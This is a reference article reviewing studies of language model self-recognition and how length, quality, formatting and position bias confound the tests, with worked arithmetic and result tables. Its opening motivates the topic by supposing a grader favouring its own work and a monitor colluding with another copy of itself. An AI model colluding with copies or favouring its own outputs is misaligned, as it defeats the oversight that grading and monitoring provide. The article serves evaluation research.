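# Length, quality and formatting confounds in language model self-recognition tests

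## How self-recognition tests work and how surface cues can pass them

In language model research, self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text by other authors, human or machine, without a record of having written it. A language model retains nothing from earlier conversations unless someone puts the old text back into its prompt, so a model that is shown one of its own summaries in a new conversation can judge only from the text itself. The ability matters mainly because developers use models to grade other models' answers and to monitor them for misbehaviour. A grader that recognises its own work could favour it, and a monitor that recognises another copy of itself could, in the worst case, collude with it.

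Self-recognition is hard to measure because a model can pick out its own text without recognizing it. If a model tends to choose longer texts whatever the question, and its own texts are longer than the alternatives, it will usually choose correctly. The same is true if it writes better than the other models and claims whichever text reads best. Since 2024, researchers have tried in a small number of studies to measure how much recognition remains without these shortcuts.

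In their 2024 conference paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng use "self" to mean the same underlying model and do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. The evaluator is the model that judges who wrote a text, and the generator is the model that wrote it. In a self-recognition test, the evaluator is also the generator of some of the texts.

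### The two kinds of prompt

In a pairwise test, the evaluator sees two texts and has to pick the one it wrote, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues first had each model summarise a news article. In a fresh conversation, they showed it the article again with two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, one its own and the other by a person or another model. They told the model that the user had mixed up its summaries with summaries by others, asked "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?" and instructed it to answer with only the digit. The wording has changed little since then. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tell the evaluator that it produced one response in another conversation and that a different language model produced the other, then ask which is its original output.

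Researchers can count the digits the model prints or look at the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2". Panickssery and colleagues divided the probability of the correct digit by the sum of both probabilities, which gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Careful pairwise tests show each pair twice, with the order swapped, because models have a position bias, meaning they tend to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. An evaluator that always answered "1" would score 100% if its own text always came first and 0% if it always came last, but over both orders it scores 50%, the chance rate. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the options reversed GPT-4's answer in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. The bias also varies with the model and the number of answers, so it can't be measured once and subtracted. In *Self-Recognition in Language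 Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues tested ten models and found that Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no bias with two answers and a strong one with three or five. Longer answers amplified any existing bias in the models they plotted.

In a single-text test, the evaluator sees one text and says whether it wrote it, yes or no. This removes the chance to compare texts and introduces attribution bias, a tendency to claim or deny nearly everything. GPT-4 denied almost every summary that Panickssery and colleagues showed it, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 claimed most of them. With such a bias, raw accuracy depends on how many of the texts are the evaluator's own. St. Amand and colleagues correct for this by giving the evaluator's own texts and other texts half the weight each, so an evaluator that always gives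 the same answer scores 50%. They also run each text twice, swapping which digit stands for "mine".

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) compare the probability of "Yes" after the model's own text with its probability after the other author's text, and count how often the first is higher. A model that answers "Yes" to every text can still do well on this measure if it gives "Yes" a slightly higher probability after its own. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the study of news summaries.)

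Tests also differ in where they put the candidate texts in the conversation. Most studies paste them into a single user message. St. Amand and colleagues also tried placing them in earlier assistant turns, so that they looked like the model's own previous responses.

### The early positive results

The study by Panickssery and colleagues did much to raise the question of self-recognition. It used 2,000 news articles from XSUM, which pairs BBC stories with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs stories with three or four lines of highlights. Without any special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of two other models and of people with 73.5% accuracy. Human-written summaries were the easiest for all three models to distinguish from their own. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

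The claim that all three models beat chance (50%) is weakly supported. By the paper's confidence scores, GPT-4 reached 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN, but Llama 2 reached only 0.51 on each. GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 on XSUM and 0.48 on CNN, so it beats chance only when the two are averaged.

GPT-4's result is much harder to attribute to noise, but a shortcut could explain it. Panickssery and colleagues matched punctuation and capitalization to the human summaries and removed bullet points and opening lines such as "Here are some highlights", but they could not remove differences in quality. Their human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favored its own summaries far more strongly than the raters did. When asked which CNN summary it preferred, it chose its own with an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 when asked which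 one it had written. GPT-4 could therefore have produced the whole recognition score by identifying whichever summary it preferred as its own. Panickssery and colleagues interpret the link in the opposite direction, with recognition driving preference, and ran fine-tuning experiments to support that.

The other early result came from Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), who included a self-recognition task in a larger set of tests of what models know about themselves and their situation. As Ackerman and Panickssery describe the task, a model reads the start of a human-written text, from sources such as Reddit or the EU AI Act, writes a plausible continuation, and later has to tell its continuation from the real one. Several larger models did better than chance, but Llama-2-7b-chat did not. Laine and colleagues were looking for the prompts and models that lead to success on the task, and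 they did not determine how the models succeed.

Both results concern models that are now several generations old. Later studies have not settled the question. St. Amand and colleagues describe a literature in which some studies report robust recognition and others report little or none, and they attribute much of the disagreement to how each study built its test.

### Length, quality and formatting as confounds

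A confound is a difference between a model's own text and the alternatives that lets the model answer correctly without recognising authorship. Length, quality and formatting are three confounds that recur in this literature.

Length is the simplest surface cue. If one author habitually writes more than the other, length can identify who wrote each text. Quality becomes a cue when a model claims authorship of whichever text seems better, which researchers call the quality heuristic. Formatting includes layout, such as bullet points and headings, and habitual openings. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user or express excitement about the prompt, while Claude 3 Opus often opened with a half-refusal like "As an AI system, I cannot help with that" before helping.

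Much of the difference in length and formatting between models comes from how developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. They first train it to imitate written demonstrations, then have people or another model compare several of its answers and train it towards the preferred ones. Developers use different demonstrations and raters, so their models' answers probably differ in length and formatting. The effect on length appears even within a single model family. In Ackerman and Panickssery's data, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B wrote continuations with a median length 0.57 times that of its base version, but its one-sentence news summaries were 1.2 times as long. Some of this difference may come from the base model, whose output can be degenerate.

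Davidson and colleagues point out that preference training repeatedly shows a model similar machine-written answers and rewards it for the best one. They conjecture that the model may come to take "self" to mean whatever its training marks as best, even if it could hardly have written that answer. This would explain why the models they tested tended to pick the best answer as their own, but they did not test the conjecture about training itself.

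### What a length rule would score

A little arithmetic shows how far a shortcut can carry an evaluator. Suppose its own text is the longer one in a share *q* of the pairs. Suppose also that it ignores authorship and picks the longer text with probability *s*. It is then right in two situations: its own text is longer and it picks the longer one, or its own text is shorter and it picks the shorter one. Its accuracy is

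accuracy = *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

A hypothetical evaluator that picks the longer text 90% of the time (*s* = 0.9) would score 74% if its own text were longer in 80% of the pairs (*q* = 0.8), since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. That is about GPT-4's score on the news summaries. The same evaluator would score 26% if its own text were longer in only 20% of the pairs, and exactly 50% if it were longer in half of them.

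Real values of *q* can be more extreme than that. Ackerman and Panickssery compared the lengths of Llama 3 8B's texts with those of human texts in four collections. (The caption to their figures has "shorter" where the length ratios show it should be "longer".) The last column below gives the imaginary evaluator's results on their data.

| Type of text | Pairs in which Llama 3 8B's text was longer than the human one | Score of an evaluator that picks the longer text 90% of the time |
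|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN articles | 98% | 88% |
| One-sentence summaries (XSUM) | 96% | 87% |
| Continuations of texts (SAD) | 83% | 76% |
| Answers about Wikipedia passages (Dolly) | 32% | 36% |

Llama 3 8B itself did not follow length this closely. The correlation between relative length and the model's choices ranged from 0.03 on the continuations to 0.41 on Dolly. Still, a researcher who saw only the first three scores in the last column might well report strong self-recognition.

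A shortcut can push a score below chance as easily as above it. An evaluator that can't tell the texts apart scores 50%, so one that scores 26% over many pairs is telling them apart quite reliably but picking the wrong one. This seems to have happened when Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 only to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, and its self-recognition score on CNN fell from 0.48 to 0.17. The drop makes sense if GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually the shorter ones and the model kept picking the longer text on the self-recognition test. The lengths that Ackerman and Panickssery report fit this explanation, since Llama 3 8B's summaries were 1.6 times as long as GPT-3.5's at the median, but about as long as GPT-4's.

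The other lesson concerns how to remove a cue. One can rewrite the formula as

accuracy = ½ + 2(*q* − ½)(*s* − ½).

When *q* is one half, the second term is zero, however strongly the evaluator prefers long texts. It is also zero if the two texts in every pair are equally long, because the evaluator then can't use length to choose between them. Equalising a cue therefore stops it from raising accuracy above 50%, so any accuracy above that must come from something else, which could be recognition or another cue still in the texts. The same formula applies to quality, with *q* as the share of pairs in which the evaluator's own text seems better, and to any formatting habit that marks one text of a pair.

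Averaging across rivals can also mislead. An evaluator that follows its rule nine times in ten scores 74% against a rival with *q* = 0.8 and 26% against one with *q* = 0.2, for an average of 50%. That average looks like an inability to recognize its own text, even though the evaluator followed its rule equally often against both rivals.

### Three abilities behind one score

A high score can reflect any of three abilities, and they differ a good deal in what they imply about the model.

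The least demanding way for a model to pass a self-recognition test is to pick the text it prefers, which requires no idea of an author. To check for this, St. Amand and colleagues gave their evaluators prompts that were nearly identical to the authorship prompts but asked which response was better, to see how closely the two sets of answers matched.

Telling two authors apart is a more demanding ability, which Ackerman and Panickssery call "discriminability". It means detecting consistent differences between two sets of texts, or detecting that one text is more human-like than the other. This can be enough to pass a test against human writing, because an evaluator that identifies the machine-written text, and identifies itself as a machine, will answer correctly without any information about its own style. That method doesn't work in tests against other models, which is one reason to keep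 the two kinds of result separate.

Self-recognition in the full sense means knowing which author is oneself, and it requires knowledge of one's own style. A model can tell two authors apart without knowing which one it is, as the base version of Llama 3 8B shows. Its news summaries were longer than the human ones, and Ackerman and Panickssery found that it used length to separate the two but attributed the longer text to the human. It did worse on the original summaries than on ones of equal length, as the formula predicts for an evaluator with a high *q* and an *s* below one half.

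The assistant version used the same cue, length, in the right direction. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that length may not have been a confound here, but part of what the model had learned in training about how it writes. This is a fair challenge to the usual definition, since a person who recognises an old letter of theirs by its rambling is also using length. But their own data count against this suggestion. The human texts were usually longer on the Dolly answers, and Llama 3 8B still favoured the longer text, which lowered its accuracy. A model that had learned how long its answers to that kind of question tend to be would have favoured the shorter one. It seems more likely that the model applied a general rule that long texts are its own, or simply preferred long texts.

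## Comparisons across models: picking the better answer

The suspicion that models pass these tests by picking the better text as their own comes mainly from a November 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues. The study tested ten models against each other, so most had to tell their own text from that of both stronger and weaker models. A model that recognises its own writing should identify it regardless of which model wrote the alternative, but one that picks the better text should do well against weaker models and badly against stronger ones.

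### Ten models and their security questions

Davidson and colleagues based their test on the security questions that companies use to confirm a customer's identity. They asked each model to write a question whose answer would help it tell whether another instance of itself or a different model had responded. They then put the questions to all ten models without explaining their purpose, and nothing in a model's context showed which questions it had written. Finally, each model saw a question with two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and had to pick the one it had most likely generated.

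Davidson and colleagues tested ten of the most capable models available in 2024: Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B and Command R+. Each model wrote 500 questions. The researchers removed duplicates, sampled 300 questions per model and discarded answers that named a model or its maker, which left between 50 and 200 usable questions per model. In the two-answer tests, they paired each model's answer with those of the other nine models in both orders, giving 18 comparisons per question. Three or five answers can be arranged in too many ways to test them all, so they drew 30 arrangements at random. Across all settings, each model gave more than 45,000 verdicts.

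Many of the questions ask for an arbitrary choice, such as inventing an entity and describing three of its powers. These have no correct answer, and a model that could predict its own choices could easily find its answer. Other questions test a skill. For example, one of Gemini's asks how often the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Only GPT-4 gave the correct answer, three. The other nine models answered four, five, six or eight. An evaluator that now counts the letters correctly, and assumes it did so the first time, will pick GPT-4's answer as its own. On questions like this, an evaluator can easily end up choosing the answer that looks right, whether or not it wrote it.

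The questions did not work well as identity checks. When answers had no length limit, at most three of the ten models reached 80% accuracy on any question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Some models exceeded 90% on a few questions, but mostly where their answers had a distinctive opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

### A hidden score for each answer

Results for two, three and five answers are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 50%, 33% and 20%. Davidson and colleagues put them on one scale by assuming that the evaluator gives each answer a hidden score and picks the highest. The score of another model's answer is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score of the evaluator's own answer is drawn from the same distribution shifted by *X*.

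With two answers, the evaluator is right when its own answer gets the higher score. The difference between the two scores also follows a normal distribution, with mean *X* and variance 2, so

accuracy = Φ(*X*/√2),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *t*. If *X* is 0, accuracy is 50%, and if *X* is 1, it is 76%. With more answers on show, the evaluator's own has to beat several rivals at once. An evaluator that scores 70% with two answers has an *X* of about 0.74, and the same *X* gives roughly 56% with three answers and 41% with five. Running the calculation backwards turns a five-answer result into its two-answer equivalent.

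For many of the models, the three converted results were close, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better with three or five answers than with two, even after the conversion, and GPT-4 and Mixtral did worse.

Davidson and colleagues describe *X* as the model's capability to recognise itself, but nothing in the formula ties it to authorship. *X* is positive whenever an evaluator tends to score its own text above the alternatives, possibly because that text is better. *X* is negative whenever accuracy falls below 50%, and a negative capability makes little sense.

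### The stronger model's answer tends to win

For several models accuracy did fall below 50%, in some cases well below. Davidson and colleagues' breakdown of the two-answer results by rival helps explain why. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, attributing Opus's answer to itself in the remaining cases. In terms of the hidden score, *X* is about 1.66 for Opus in this pairing and −0.74 for GPT-3.5.

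Across the panel, weaker models consistently picked stronger models' answers, stronger models picked their own, and the ten evaluators roughly agreed on which models' answers they preferred. The resulting order resembled public leaderboards such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models asked to find their own answer look for the best one, regardless of who wrote it. The pattern also held when the researchers asked for answers of at most 100 or 250 words.

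A rival explanation is that Opus and Llama 3 70B may simply write more recognisably. The researchers compared the models' answers by converting them to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. Apart from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the models that did badly at picking their own answers had answers much more similar to one another's than the models that did well. This could explain the high scores, but not the scores well below 50%. A model whose answers look like everyone else's should score about 50%, and GPT-3.5 scored 30% against Opus.

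The choices were also too consistent to be guesses. Davidson and colleagues looked for cases in which an evaluator always picked one model's answer over another's in the two-answer tests, and checked whether it kept that order in the three-answer tests. Their counts for the ten evaluators add up to 985 cases in which the preference stayed the same and 18 in which it reversed.

GPT-4 is an exception. It ranked near the top of the leaderboards at the time, so if the models were picking the best answer, GPT-4 should have been among those that chose their own answers most often. But it picked its own unrestricted answers only 40% of the time when they contained no characteristic opening or refusal. Either the leaderboards are a poor guide to which answers looked best on these questions, or GPT-4 was choosing by some other standard.

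Davidson and colleagues had no objective measure of answer quality, so they can't say whether quality explains the models' choices. They acknowledge this and call the quality explanation a conjecture. The evidence for it in the choice matrix is that the order of preference resembles a leaderboard ranking, with one large exception.

### Asking for a preference, and swapping the questions

In the first of two experiments that test the explanation more directly, Davidson and colleagues kept the questions, the answers and nearly all of the prompt, but asked the evaluator which response it preferred instead of which it had generated. Some individual preferences became stronger, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Evaluators would behave this way if they judged authorship by quality. They would also do so if they recognised their own text and preferred it for that reason, but this doesn't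 fit the weaker models, which chose other models' answers under both prompts.

In the second experiment, the researchers first hid the question from the evaluator, then paired answers to two unrelated questions, with both questions still hidden. For many models, the choices between unrelated answers moved towards 50%, most noticeably for Llama 3 8B. It is hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of quantum computing, so a preference for quality should affect these choices less. A habitual style should still be visible in each text, so the result is evidence against recognition by style. It is not conclusive, because using unrelated questions also removes the easiest way to judge style, which is to compare how two authors handle the same request.

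The conjecture that preference training teaches a model to equate "self" with "best" was meant to explain these results, but Davidson and colleagues noticed that it does not explain why models from different companies agree on what is best. They suggest that large groups of human raters have similar tastes wherever a company recruits them, so companies end up training their models towards a similar target. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

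### How far one shared standard explains the choices

The choice matrix allows a further check, which is this reference's own and not one Davidson and colleagues made. Suppose Opus and GPT-3.5 judged answers by exactly the same standard, which favoured Opus's answer in a share *p* of the pairs. Opus would be right in a share *p* of the pairs and GPT-3.5 in 1 − *p*, so their accuracies would add up to 1 whatever the standard was.

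The measured accuracies add up to 1.18. If Opus chose its own answer 88% of the time, GPT-3.5 should have chosen its own 12% of the time under the same standard, but it did so 30% of the time. Each figure has a standard error below 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Each model also judged extra questions of its own, but this should matter little because models did no better on their own questions. Besides the shared preference, something specific to each evaluator seems to affect its choices. This could be self-recognition or a preference for its own writing style.

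The hidden-score model gives a rough estimate of how much of each result comes from self-preference. Let *g* be the two evaluators' shared preference for Opus's answers, and let *b* be the bonus each gives its own answers, assumed equal for both. When Opus evaluates, both effects favor its own answer, so *g* + *b* = 1.66. When GPT-3.5 evaluates, the shared preference counts against its own answer, so *b* − *g* = −0.74. Together these give *g* = 1.20 and *b* = 0.46. On these assumptions, the shared preference is more than twice as large as the bonus. If the answers had been equally good, the bonus alone would have given each model an accuracy of about 63%.

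Another possible explanation is that the two models apply the same standard with different reliability. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues add position bias to the hidden-score model by giving a fixed number of extra points to whichever answer is in the favoured position. Across both orders, a strong position bias moves accuracy towards 50%, whether it would otherwise be higher or lower. If Opus had no position bias and GPT-3.5 had one worth 2 points of hidden score, the shared standard would produce an accuracy of 88% for Opus and 30% for GPT-3.5, even with no bonus for a model's own text.

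A bias of that size is plausible. It implies that GPT-3.5 would reverse its choice in about 59% of pairs when the order changed, and Panickssery and colleagues measured 58% for GPT-3.5 on news summaries. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, and Opus has a position bias of its own, so GPT-3.5's would have to be somewhat stronger still. Even so, a sum of 1.18 is weak evidence of self-recognition in this pair. The evidence would be more convincing if both models in a pair chose their own answer more than half the time, because position bias can pull an accuracy towards 50% but not past it.

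The average accuracy provides a check on the rest of the matrix. For each model, Davidson and colleagues report the share of 250 questions on which its two-answer accuracy fell into each five-point band. Using the middle of each band, the average over all ten models is about 51%, though the width of the bands means it could be anywhere between 48% and 54%. If the models all applied one shared standard equally reliably, the average would be exactly 50%. With an average of about 51%, a typical pair of accuracies adds up to about 1.02, so the pairing of Opus with GPT-3.5 is unusual.

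An average near 50% fits Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that there was no general or consistent self-recognition among these ten models. If most of them had recognised even a modest part of their own output, and used that to choose, the average should have been visibly higher. Particular models may still recognise their own output, because a model that favours its own style can be offset in the average by one that tends to reject its own. GPT-4's low score suggests that some models do reject their own.

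### Twenty-one models and four kinds of task

St. Amand and colleagues (August 2026) used an outside measure of how good each model's answers are, which the earlier study lacked. They took each model's Arena score from the March 2026 leaderboard. The Arena score is a chess-style rating based on people's votes between two models' answers to the same prompt.

The 21 models tested come from seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot) and range from Llama 3.1 8B (Arena score 1211) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1453). Three of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 24 evaluators. The newest models date from 2025, so the results are much more current than results from 2024 but don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

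All models answered the same 250 prompts in four kinds of task:

- 50 requests to summarise a WikiHow article in one long, detailed paragraph
- 100 miscellaneous requests that people had put to chatbots
- 50 safety-related questions, such as how to fake a bank statement to get a loan
- 50 programming problems

St. Amand and colleagues then showed each evaluator its own answers and the other models' answers, either in pairs or one at a time. The answers appeared either in a user message or in earlier assistant turns. When a pair appeared in assistant turns, the evaluator saw the same request twice, each time followed by one of the answers, and then a message explaining that a different model's text had replaced one of its two replies.

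In user-turn pairs, average accuracy varied widely between evaluators. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 80% or more in all four kinds of task, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on the summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% in several of the tasks, as some of the 2024 models had.

Evaluators with higher Arena scores tended to be more accurate in user-turn pairs, with correlations from 0.58 on the summaries to 0.80 on the safety questions. This correlation alone is weak evidence of how they identified their answers, because both the quality heuristic and better self-recognition in more capable models would produce it. Under the quality heuristic, the highest-rated model would do well because its answers are paired only with those of lower-rated models, and the lowest-rated model would do badly for the opposite reason.

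### Accuracy against stronger and weaker rivals

To separate the two, St. Amand and colleagues looked at how the same evaluator fared against different rivals. They fitted the equation

*y* = *βx* + *α*,

where *y* is the evaluator's accuracy against a particular rival and *x* is the evaluator's Arena score minus the rival's. The slope *β* is the same for everyone, while each evaluator has its own baseline *α* in each kind of task. An evaluator that is good at these tests in general simply gets a higher baseline. The slope reflects only whether it does better against weaker rivals than against stronger ones.

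It does, in all four formats:

| Format | Gain in accuracy per 100 points of Arena score |
|---|---|
| Pairs, user turn | 0.15 |
| Single texts, user turn | 0.06 |
| Pairs, assistant turn | 0.09 |
| Single texts, assistant turn | 0.05 |

In user-turn pairs, the evaluator's accuracy is about 30 percentage points higher against a rival rated 100 points below it than against one rated 100 points above it. If the evaluator were recognising its own style, its accuracy should not depend nearly this much on the rival's rating, unless weaker models also write more distinctively.

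The slopes are smaller for single texts partly because of the scoring. Half the score comes from the evaluator's verdicts on its own texts, which are the same whichever rival it is compared with, so a given effect on the other verdicts moves the score only half as much. Doubling the two slopes to correct for this gives 0.12 and 0.10. The user-turn slope is then still somewhat steeper for pairs, while the two assistant-turn slopes are about equal. Evaluators appear to use the quality heuristic even without seeing the texts side by side.

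For user-turn pairs, evaluators' accuracy rises with their rating lead over the rival about as steeply as their share of human votes would. Under the usual formula for chess-style ratings, a model with a lead of *d* points wins a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. An evaluator that picked each answer as its own as often as Arena voters preferred that answer would therefore gain about 0.14 in accuracy per 100 points, close to the 0.15 that St. Amand and colleagues measured. They do not make this comparison themselves, and it is approximate because the voters saw different prompts.

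Besides the slope, St. Amand and colleagues report *R*², the share of the variation in accuracy that the difference in Arena ratings explains after each evaluator's baseline is removed. It ranges from 0.23 to 0.34 across the four formats, so the rating gap accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in an evaluator's accuracy across its rivals.

Some of the variation that the difference in Arena scores leaves unexplained comes from sources other than recognition. In three of the four kinds of task, the accuracy figure for each pair of models rests on 50 prompts, so sampling error alone can move it by about seven percentage points. An Arena score also summarizes a model's overall appeal, so it misses cases where a generally weaker model wrote the better solution to a particular programming problem or a generally stronger one refused to answer. The Arena difference therefore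 probably explains less of the variation than a measure of each answer's quality would have.

### Authorship and preference judgements

The second test uses the evaluators' own judgments of quality. St. Amand and colleagues gave their preference prompts, in user turns only, to the 18 evaluators that answered without step-by-step reasoning. For single texts, they asked whether each one met the evaluator's own standards. They then compared each evaluator's recognition accuracy with how strongly it favoured its own text.

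When evaluators compared pairs of texts, those that identified their own text more often also tended to rate it higher more often, with an *R*² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the kind of task. When they judged single texts, *R*² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. The low end of that range is hard to interpret because both measures are close to chance in the single-text format, and so little variation lowers *R*² even if the two are related.

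St. Amand and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the quality heuristic is "a dominant confound" in every format they tested, but they also write that it accounts for only part of recognition performance. Both statements can be true only if "dominant" means something fairly modest. An *R*² of 0.23 to 0.34 does not show that quality explains most of the variation in accuracy, even allowing for the crudeness of Arena scores, and most evaluators' estimated accuracy against rivals with equal scores was still above chance. They also didn't compare quality with any other confound, so they can't rank it first. "Pervasive" would be a better description, because the effect appears in all four formats and is large in user-turn pairs, the format on which most of the literature relies.

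The much higher figures for preference don't support the stronger claim. The Arena regressions compare one evaluator's results against different rivals, while the preference figures compare evaluators with each other, each averaged over all its rivals. These averages can match even when the individual choices differ: an evaluator that picks its own text in 70% of pairs under both prompts may have made the same choice both times in every pair, or may have picked its own text both times in as few as 40% of pairs. Only a pair-by-pair comparison would show whether the evaluator was giving the same answer to both questions.

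Even if an evaluator always claimed the text it rated higher, this would not show which judgement drives the other. The evaluator may decide which text is better and then claim it as its own, as Davidson and colleagues believe, or it may recognise its own text and then rate it higher, as Panickssery and colleagues argued for GPT-4. St. Amand and colleagues showed that the second explanation is possible, because training models to recognise their own text generally made them prefer it too. However, models without that training may behave differently.

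Recognition and preference could also be correlated without either influencing the other. A more capable model writes better answers, so it has good reason to prefer them, and it may separately be a better judge of style. Comparing many models would then show a strong correlation even if no model used quality to decide who wrote a text. This can't fully explain the results, because a poor judge of style would score 50% and the weakest evaluators scored lower. For evaluators above chance, though, the correlation is consistent with all three explanations.

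A fourth possibility is that both judgements rest on how familiar a text seems. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measures something like this. Five assistant models read their own and each other's responses to the same 20 prompts, and the paper records each model's entropy, or how uncertain it is about the next word or word fragment. Each model had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. Shared quality can't explain this, because if all five models had found the best writer easiest to predict, they would have had their lowest entropy on the same model's responses.

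The difference grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). So larger models, at least, have access to a signal that marks their own text and doesn't depend on the text being better. These entropy measurements do not show that a model uses the signal when asked who wrote a text. If it does, the signal could support real recognition, or it could just make the model's own style more appealing to it, which would raise both its preference for its own text and its claims of authorship.

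The Arena score is also ambiguous, because human voters may well reward longer and more correct responses, and St. Amand and colleagues controlled for neither length nor correctness. Some of the apparent effect of quality in the regressions could come from evaluators that check the answers and claim the correct one as their own, as in the letter-counting question, and some from evaluators that pick the longer text.

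## Experiments that equalise length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that human and machine judges both tend to favour longer answers. Evaluators that seemed to identify the better answer as their own may therefore have been choosing the longer one. Showing them texts of equal length would test this.

### Trimming every text to the same length

Ackerman and Panickssery ran the central experiment on the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 texts each from CNN, XSUM and SAD, and 1,188 from Dolly. They showed the model pairs of texts, one its own and one by another author, along with the source article or opening passage and the writer's instructions. The other author was a person, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, one of two Llama 2 models or the base version of Llama 3 8B, though not every model appeared in every collection.

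When texts kept their original lengths, Llama 3 8B could distinguish its own from human texts on all four datasets, and from other models' texts on all but SAD. The researchers called this level of success "surprisingly high" and looked for a cause. They found that the model usually wrote more than the humans, except on Dolly, and often more than the other models. On CNN, its text was longer than Claude 2's in 79% of pairs and longer than GPT-3.5's in 98%.

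They tried removing the length difference by keeping only texts that were equally long across authors, and separately by cutting every text to the same number of characters. Both methods gave qualitatively similar results, so they reported the trimmed version, which left more texts to work with.

Every text has to be trimmed, including those by the author who writes less. If a researcher cut only the longer text in each pair to match the shorter one, the cut text would often break off mid-sentence. Llama 3 8B's summary was longer than the human one in 96% of XSUM pairs, so an evaluator could score 96% by claiming whichever text looked unfinished, the same score it could get by claiming the longer text without any trimming.

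When the texts were trimmed, Llama 3 8B lost most or all of its ability to tell its own from those of other assistant models. It could still tell them from the base version's texts, which can be degenerate and so easy to spot. Against human text, its accuracy fell on most datasets but stayed above chance, at roughly 66% to 73%. Its accuracy rose on Dolly, where favouring long texts had lowered it before trimming.

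### What survives against human text

Ackerman and Panickssery argue that this pattern fits real self-recognition. Developers train their assistants in similar ways, so a model that can recognise its own style should find it hard to distinguish its text from other assistants' text and easy to distinguish it from people's. But a model that can only recognise machine-written text, and identifies itself as an AI, would produce the same pattern.

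Their main evidence for self-knowledge is that the base version failed the test even on trimmed texts. They conclude that a model probably has to see its own output during assistant training before it can recognise it. This is plausible, but assistant training also teaches a model that it is an AI. The base version lacks that training, so it could fail just because it doesn't connect "you" with the machine-written text.

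They also checked a cue that doesn't depend on length. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and Llama 3 8B predicted its own texts better than human ones. It did so in 99% of the SAD pairs, so an evaluator that always claimed the more predictable text would have been almost always right there. But Llama 3 8B apparently didn't use this cue. The correlation between perplexity and its choices never exceeded 0.16 and usually had the wrong sign. The entropy differences in *From Simulation to Enaction* are a closely related signal, and this result suggests that a model can have such a signal without using it.

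The perplexity check may have missed a difference that was present during the test, though. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) found that perplexity separates Llama 3.1 8B's news summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the model is given the article and instructions, but no better than chance when it isn't. In the earlier study, Llama 3 8B's XSUM summaries had the lower perplexity in only 54% of pairs, which suggests that the researchers measured perplexity without the article, although the model could see the article during the test.

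Ardoin and colleagues also matched texts by length, but they examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, instead of asking it who wrote each text. They trained a simple classifier to tell from these activations whether a summary was the model's own or a person's. To check for the influence of surface cues, they put all summaries in lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the tenth of the pairs that were closest in length, which differed by fewer than 22 characters. The classifier's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every group of articles.

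Short texts of nearly equal length therefore still contain plenty of information for telling a model's writing from a person's. Much of this information seems to be common to machine writing in general, since the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B was 98.0% accurate when that model wrote the machine summaries and 98.7% accurate when Ministral 3 8B wrote them.

The reverse was not true. A classifier built on Ministral was 99.9% accurate on Ministral's summaries but only 77% to 81% accurate on those of three Llama models. Ardoin and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that each model leaves its own traces, but length could also explain them. Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for people. A classifier that had partly learned to associate Ministral with long summaries would misclassify some of the Llama summaries as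 human.

Another recent study, *Know Thyself?* (2025), deals with length by testing ten models on two separate collections of texts.

### What trimming and selecting cost

Trimming removes the ends of answers, including any habitual way a model has of finishing them. It also leaves less text where a model's style could appear. Davidson and colleagues compared embeddings of answers from their ten models and found that the models were easier to separate when the answers were longer. The problem is worst for XSUM, where a whole summary is one sentence of 20 to 30 words.

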